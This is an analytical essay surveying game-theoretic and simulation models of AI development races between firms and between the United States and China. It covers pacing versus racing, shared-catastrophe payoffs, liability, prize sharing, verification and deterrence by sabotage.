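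Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold's speed rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.02 instead of 0.05, and racing stops being an equilibrium at 0.04 instead of 0.10. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the speed of safety research gets to the firms' top speed.

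The model unrealistically assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. If one developer thinks current models are well below it and another thinks they crossed it a year ago, the two developers can't coordinate on staying at it.

### What rivals can see

In the model so far, each firm notices immediately when the other speeds up. In another version, a firm deploys each new capability after a fixed lag, and until then the capability is hidden from the rival and brings no profit or danger. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can react. The rival can race too once it finds out, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the lead is permanent.

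In the numerical example with a hazard of 0.075, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about six years. At 0.055, just above the point where pacing becomes possible, the limit is about one year. These are long lags, but growth in the example is slow. If growth, hazard and discounting were all ten times as fast, the limits would be about seven and a half months and five weeks. Above a hazard of 0.10, secrecy no longer matters, because a firm that raced while its rival paced would lose more from the danger than it gained from racing, even if the rival never found out.

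*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) monitor it. Openness could make Armstrong and colleagues' one-off race more dangerous. But when rivals can respond to each other, it also has a large benefit, because a firm can slow down without fearing that its rival will secretly pull ahead.

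*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that the outcome of a race can depend on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. Its model assumes that firms advance at full speed until they stop for good, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and have no reason to continue. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain eventually.

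The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose each firm suspects the other of being the kind that never stops. In the version where the danger is high enough that firms want to stop immediately if their rivals do, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

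Better monitoring can make matters worse when trust is moderate. It gives each firm a reason to keep going until it sees the other stop, because waiting for proof now has less of a downside. If both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to follow almost immediately. A half-built monitoring system could therefore be worse than either none or a very good one.

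### The prize and the shared danger

Gan uses a model of three AI labs to separate two causes of haste, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, computing power and safety knowledge change from month to month, but each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. The labs take account of each other's choices when they set these shares, but do not adjust them during the race.

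The inputs describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates. The main ones come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. In that example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

Delay reduces danger in this model because safety knowledge keeps growing. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months with dangerous systems in use. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

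Arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a racing lab's expected payoff. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting the payoff sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the commercial prize. The lab's own delay affects only a third of the industry's hazard, and the lab doesn't count its rivals' losses. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275, or 0.0825. A common rule delays all three labs at once and leaves their odds of winning unchanged, so a cut of 0.0025 is enough to justify the month.

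| What hurries the labs | Cut in total hazard needed to justify a month | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

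The share of the problem due to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaging over the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest and 35% to the externality, but no single division is correct because the two causes multiply each other. Removing either one alone would achieve most of what a common rule does.

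The contest's large role also comes partly from how Gan calibrated the model, setting the prize's sensitivity to speed so that racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. In a milder scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 25% under racing and 3.8% under a common rule, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

The best common rule in the main scenario nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power, and takeoff lasts almost six years. If a rule could delay takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a longer delay, which would be extremely hard to negotiate and even harder to maintain.

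Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less if labs can still choose their own speed. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, could reduce risk without slowing the race.

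Restraint by one lab also reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. The restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, so a selfish lab would never volunteer. The rivals' response depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the rest of a lab's business. If the prize is worth relatively less than in this scenario, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

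Open publication could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would share the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would bring AGI closer for every lab and increase the danger to everyone in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh the full danger against the full benefit of speed. This would remove both causes of the race. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, a possibility that Gan leaves out.

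### How shared ruin cancels out

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026). In his model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each state loses 200.

The state that deploys first expects a payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60. The other gets none of the prize but suffers the same disaster, so it expects −0.5 × 200 = −100. Both states expect a large loss, but being first is better by 40. If each state lost 2,000 in a disaster instead of 200, the expected payoffs would be −960 and −1,000, and being first would still be better by 40.

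In general, let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D each state's loss from a disaster, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state subtracts one payoff from the other. If S is below one half, being first is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], which is 20 in the example.

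Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if V is above 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region", in which a state deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying. When D is 2,000, the region stretches from 20 to 2,020. As the danger grows, the states still deploy at the same point, but more of those deployments have a negative expected payoff.

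A larger disaster does make a state more eager to be first if it thinks it is the safer of the two, so the state that worries most about disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. If D is the size of the disaster, being first is then worth an extra 0.1 × D, which is 20 when D is 200 and 200 when D is 2,000.

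Liability prevents the cancellation because only the state that deploys has to pay. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D for unsafe AGI would prevent every deployment whose expected harm to the two states exceeds its benefits. In the example, a state would then deploy only if V is above 420. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up collateral worth twice a global catastrophe. But a much smaller penalty can stop a particular deployment, because the expected penalty only has to match the advantage of being first. When V is 100, that advantage is 40, so a penalty of 80 with a 50% chance of having to pay it is enough, however large the disaster would be.

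Courts might not survive the worst disasters, so Tan wants developers to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. A government could require this of its own companies, but two rival states have no common authority to hold the deposits.

Sharing the prize, as under a windfall clause, also works here. At V = 100, if the follower receives 40% of the prize, the leader expects 30 from it and the follower 20. The difference of 10 only just covers the cost of deployment, so being first is no longer an advantage. With an equal split, being first is not an advantage at any V. Tan recommends combining prize sharing with monitoring. He expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when states can confirm that their rivals are far from AGI, but to destabilize the end, when a state may rush out an unsafe system because it sees that its rival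 is about to finish.

### When greater danger deters

In the numerical example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing can't last when the hazard is 0.04, and racing can't last when it is 0.12. In Tan's model, raising D tenfold does not change when states deploy. The models therefore differ on what a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, might do. Tan expects one to have little effect unless it leads to liability or prize-sharing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a warning that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard from 0.04 to 0.06 would make pacing possible.

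Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the rival. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so waiting means the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other, so waiting can mean nobody takes the risk.

Suppose we change Tan's example so that when one state waits, the other deploys only with some probability, and both get 0 if neither deploys. Deploying first is still worth −60. Waiting is now worth −100 multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys, so it is better unless that chance is above 60%. If a disaster means a loss of 2,000, waiting is better unless the chance is above 96%. Greater danger therefore deters a state from deploying unless its rival is certain to deploy, in which case the danger cancels out.

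Nuclear deterrence, which Tan compares with AGI, is the opposite extreme. A state that refrains from a first strike survives if its rival also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. Tan argues that AGI is different because waiting provides no protection. That is true if the rival is about to deploy, but a state whose rival is also willing to wait is in much the same position as the nuclear powers.

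His result therefore fits the end of a race better than the beginning. He describes it as a model of a race already under way. He contrasts it with work from RAND, an American research organization, in which the two sides choose before the race starts and enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Near the end of a race, a state might well be 60% sure that its rival will deploy, in which case it would deploy too, even in the modified example. If each state believes this about the other, both will deploy and so make both beliefs correct.

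The models also differ on how much danger remains if one side waits while the other races. In Tan's model, all of it remains. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows to the threshold's speed removes the danger until its rival catches up, so it would stop racing when the hazard is above 0.10, even against a rival that never slows. But this works only if the developer is ahead. If the firms are exactly level and one slows down, the other immediately becomes the leader and creates the same danger, so slowing down achieves nothing unless the rival responds, as in Tan's model.

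The laggard may keep the leader from using its lead to improve safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology as they wait. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Its knowledge has three levels and improves at random times. At the highest level, it can deploy safely. Disaster is worse than losing, and how bad losing is depends on how hostile the states are to each other.

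Greater danger can deter states from deploying here too. In the safest equilibria of one low-enmity example, both states deploy their most powerful version if doing so has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% both wait. The states may fail to coordinate on these equilibria, however. Safety research can therefore backfire. If it cuts the danger of a deployment from 21% to 16%, both states become willing to take the risk, and the overall chance that the race ends in disaster goes up.

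This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research favours pacing, but the research improves a different option in each case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets firms that pace go faster without danger. In Stafford and colleagues' example, it makes the reckless choice less dangerous. Gan's result falls between these two. His labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, but in most of the cases he reports, the extra speed cancels only 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

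Laggards are most dangerous when enmity is high and the technology they already have gives them a reasonable chance of winning. A state in this position deploys before it understands the technology, because waiting would probably mean losing. The leader may then deploy early to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that caught up could get the same performance more safely, while one much further behind would have little reason to gamble. Outsiders might therefore make a race safer by helping either the laggard or the leader, depending on the size of the gap, but Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general policy. Reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

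## Models of rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China have no court above them, and they also have more to lose than two rival companies do. A company that comes second can still make a lot of money, while a government that falls behind in military technology may fear for its survival.

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, but foreign governments may see little difference between a company's abilities and those of its home state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

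### Relative power and the security dilemma

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states with no central authority to protect them try to preserve their power relative to their rivals. In this view, states compete because they need security, even if they have no wish to dominate anyone.

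Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this into a formula. A state's security is

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ, the rivalry coefficient, is how much the state minds its rival's progress. Suppose that racing adds 10 to a state's capability and pacing adds 6. A state then gains 4 by racing, whatever its rival does. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that both sides cut safety to the lowest workable level.

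But the formula has no term for danger. If ψ is 0.5, each state gets 5 from a mutual race and only 3 from mutual pacing, so neither has a reason to want a slower race. If each racing state also creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 2, a state gets 5 from racing alone, 3 from mutual pacing, 1 from a mutual race and −1 from pacing alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

When ψ is higher, each state loses less from a joint slowdown, but racing is no more tempting because the gain from a state's own speed is still 4. At a ψ of 0.5, mutual pacing is better than a mutual race if the danger from each racer causes a loss greater than 1. At 0.9, the loss only has to be greater than 0.2. Governments that care mainly about relative power should therefore be quite willing to accept a common rule, as long as they believe it will bind the other side.

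That belief is hard to establish, partly because of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. A country that tries to make itself safer often threatens others without meaning to, especially if they can't tell its defensive capabilities from its offensive ones. AI makes that distinction difficult. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair or exploit them, and a missile shield protects a country from attack but also makes it safer for that country to attack first.

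Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles. Two states could go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning.

### The case that the race must be won

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States has to reach superintelligence first. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people. He writes that a lead of one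 to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI rapidly improves itself.

He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete by building power plants faster than the United States can and by stealing American algorithms. He fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence would last forever, because its robot soldiers and police would never rebel. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still experiment and correct its mistakes. He says he isn't relying on American values being better.

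He also takes the danger of losing control seriously, and considers it another reason to be far ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months on safety at a critical moment, but it would have no time for this if its lead were only two months. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this part of his case, because the leader in the model takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

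Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s, the superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, and a country that cheated by building a few more would gain little. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a few months' lead is enough. He therefore wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation, and in return the United States would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI.

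Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China won't start a preventive war while it is losing the race. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting the deal or disarm it with tolerable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

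*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's premise for the sake of argument and tries to show that it leads to the opposite conclusion. The paper assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If its benefits came gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere.

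A nuclear power that is about to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes building AGI. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they can still win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

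This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough for six months of safety work is also long enough for the laggard to see that it is losing. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because if China can steal American models, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Even if the leader gets through this period without a war, it could still lose control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that if the premise holds, losing control is more harmful and more probable. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also threaten the state that built it. A sudden leap in capability also leaves little time to replace control methods that worked only on weaker systems. They are clearly right about the harm. How much the probability rises depends on how hard it is to control more capable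 systems, and experts disagree about that.

A superintelligence that stays under control would give the few people who direct it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and one of them could use it to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might well destroy the American democracy that people who want to win the race hope to protect. But this danger may not deter the leaders who decide whether to race. The Chinese Communist Party does not govern a liberal democracy, and a leader who expects to be in charge of the system could see concentrated power as a benefit.

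Taking these dangers into account, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even verification that is far from perfect could provide that much confidence. But the low threshold depends on the payoffs they chose. A state that races alone gets only 2 because they expect even a race without a rival to end badly.

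In another example, the United States does race. It estimates a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would change its decision.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this work, think the problem rules out a treaty on AI in general, since civilian and military uses look alike and AI will spread throughout the economy. A superintelligence project is easier to monitor, because it needs unusually large data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. They acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could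 spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

### RAND's models

Aschenbrenner and his critics start from different views of the dangers and rewards. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave those values open and work out which game follows from them. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x. If at least one accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

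(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, which here is a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, and coming first is worth an extra 80, so the country gains 24. If c is 20, it accelerates whatever its rival does. If c is 30, it holds back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. The required confidence is 24/c, so it falls to 10% when c is 240.

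However large c is, a country still does better to accelerate if its rival does, because one accelerating country is enough to create all of the danger. The country faces the same loss whether or not it accelerates too, so the loss cancels out, as in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

They also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ordinary AI brings some profit in the meantime. Suppose both countries promise to hold back, and if either breaks the promise, both accelerate from the next round on. A country that breaks the promise improves its odds for only one round, but AGI will then be the dangerous kind whenever it comes. If these profits don't depend on speed, the promise holds as long as c is greater than 24 times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If that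 chance is 20%, c only has to exceed 4.8. If accelerating also brings an extra 1 in profits each round, c has to exceed 8.8.

A round is, in effect, the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond. As AGI gets closer, it becomes more likely to arrive within that time, and the condition moves back towards the original 24. Faster detection would help offset this. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation will work only if the United States and China can reliably verify each other's commitments.

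Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, the two countries can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but they end up in mutual sabotage when the game is played only once. Adding any of repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to other actors.

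Repetition probably helps less if a victim cannot recover. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that falls behind for one round regains even odds as soon as it accelerates too. But if sabotage this year leaves a country too weak to retaliate next year, the threat of retaliation deters much less, and each side has more reason to strike early.

### Four worlds

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead, and ask when each would choose to pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. Their model has five variables:

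- Δ, the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (coming second is just as good) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- σ, the uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead matters.
- s, the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

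Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These surveys covered advanced AI in general, not the danger a race would add, so 15% is little more than a reasonable guess.

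If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equal to 0.15 of capability. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the paper's formulas give these outcomes for different values of C:

| Gap (Δ) | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
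|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

The Trust world is a stag hunt. In the Subversion world, the leader is likely enough to win that it can risk pausing, while the laggard takes its only real chance to overtake.

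The danger is greatest when the two states are nearly level, because neither can pause without giving up much of its chance of winning. If they are exactly level, both may race as long as losing control is less than 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the gap is 0.3, the leader always pauses, and it still wins 82% of the time when the laggard races. The chance of catastrophe is then about 3%, compared with 15% when both race.

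The race is hardest to avoid when one state is slightly behind. At a gap of 0.1, the trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader therefore has to race too, and a mutual pause becomes possible only when C reaches 2.8, compared with 1.6 when the states are exactly level.

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. For two evenly matched states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the states always builds it, so σ works more like luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

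In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike the RAND model, a large enough danger can give a state reason to pause even if its rival races. They assume that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a state that pauses and still wins has prevented one. In the RAND model, the damage is done as soon as either country accelerates. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues leave out the danger from the loser's systems, though they acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence.

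Their pause is also more attractive than a permanent ban would be, because it is temporary and removes all the danger, and one of the states then wins safely. Two evenly matched states that pause therefore each keep a 50% chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the point where a pause would serve their interests, because researchers, the public and politicians have become more worried about losing control. But they don't estimate what value of C any government has in mind, and they accept that competition still dominates. They also note that a party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest.

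### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman see the likelihood of an attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of an attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state watches for signs that a rival is trying to dominate through AI and is ready to disable the project, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by striking data centres. If both states expect their projects to be disabled, neither gains by trying to dominate. This requires no treaty or trust, only confidence that the other side can and will retaliate.

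An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence. It uses Tan's idea of a "suicide region" to argue that shared danger won't stop the two states from racing. This is a good objection to relying on the threat of shared ruin, but a weaker one to relying on sabotage, which would harm the state trying to win the race and deny it the prize. That state would still have reason to hurry if it thought it could finish before its rival sabotaged it.

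The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Suppose a state rates the harm from domination by a rival at 100 and the harm from a war at 1,000, and that sabotage works 80% of the time. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it has less than an 8% chance of starting a war. If the state sees only a 20% chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, the limit falls to 1.6%. The threat is therefore weakest early on, when superintelligence still seems speculative, and strongest near the end of the rival's project, when there may be little time left to act.

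Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts. They write that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they don't rule out war, especially if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

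A state also has to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development, which uses similar chips and data centres. If it requires too little evidence before acting, it will attack projects that posed no threat, but if it requires too much, it may act too late. The threat of sabotage may make the distinction harder to draw by giving both sides a reason to hide their most important work.

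A state that rivals might attack has its own reason to reassure them. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that American restraint would benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would probably be extremely damaging. In the example, making domination look less likely would make sabotage less worthwhile.

### The dispute over decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's argument and Katzke and Futerman's reply both depend on the winner gaining lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this, partly because of espionage. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects China to steal American algorithms and models unless security improves drastically. A country that can't protect its models therefore has much less to gain from being first.

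According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligent attacker. A disarming strike would have to destroy virtually every warhead. A country that lost 99% of its 300 warheads would still have three, and Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States is unwilling to risk losing even one major city in a war with China. Sceptics also note that new inventions still have to go through procurement and production. A few months' lead in AI could therefore become a much smaller lead in weapons.

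Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could also speed up production and find methods nobody has thought of. No existing evidence can settle this. Rendall and colleagues say that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

If the advantage is smaller than Aschenbrenner thinks, the case for racing weakens. In the RAND example, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 60 halves the gain from accelerating, from 24 to 12, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game when c is 20. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war also weakens, because a state that expects to keep its deterrent has less reason to attack. But the danger of losing control could remain, because a system doesn't have to be far ahead of a rival country's AI to escape from the people who built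 it.

However, states act on what they believe about the advantage, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. A government that wrongly expects the winner to dominate would race as hard as one that is right.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it, by making its AI systems more resilient and learning to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the RAND model, this would raise B, the payoff from coming second, and so give the United States less reason to accelerate. China would also have less reason to accelerate if American defences reduced what it could gain by coming first. But because of the security dilemma, China might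 see the same preparations as a step towards an attack.

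## Experiments with people, language models and role-played races

Most of the models so far assume that developers and governments work out their best move. People often don't, so a model can assume only that they copy whatever has worked for others. Researchers have also had volunteers and language models play simple versions of the race, and have asked people to role-play it.

### Developers that copy success

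In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate 100 developers who race in pairs. Working safely costs a developer 1 per round and moves it forward one step, while working unsafely costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. In each round the two share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first gets a prize of 10,000. But a developer that is always unsafe runs a fixed risk of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

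Some developers are always safe, some never are, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely the developer is to switch to the other's strategy. Strategies that earn more therefore spread, even if nobody understands why they earn more.

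If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so the regular income hardly matters. Two safe developers then earn about 50 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn 75 each per round if they avoid a setback, so they do better than a safe pair as long as the risk of a setback is below 33%. But an unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, earning 150 per round if it avoids a setback, while the rival earns almost nothing. If half of the rivals are safe and half unsafe, a safe developer earns 25 on average and an unsafe one earns 112.5 before allowing for the risk, so safety spreads only if the risk is above 78%. In general, if unsafe work is s times as fast, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

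Between 33% and 78%, the developers cut corners although all of them would earn more if none did, so a rule that enforces safety makes them better off. Above 78%, they act safely without a rule, and below 33%, a rule only makes them poorer. The range in which a rule helps is wider when more developers compete. With five in each race, its upper limit rises to 94%, because a single developer that cuts corners can take the prize from all the others.

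In a very long race, the advice can reverse. If the finish is a million steps away, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, so developers depend on their regular income. When nobody monitors them, conditionally safe developers can outcompete unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, even though everyone would earn more by being unsafe as long as the risk is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators might then have to encourage risk-taking.

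That conclusion counts only the developers' own earnings. If setbacks also hurt customers or bystanders, enforcing safety would be worthwhile at a lower risk of setbacks. The model also limits the harm from a setback, because a developer can't lose more than it has earned. Han and colleagues report that the thresholds in the short race stay the same even if an unsafe developer's setback also wipes out its rival's earnings. But a safe developer that is losing the race has almost no earnings to wipe out. In Tan's model of shared catastrophe, by contrast, a disaster can leave everyone far worse off than if nobody had built anything.

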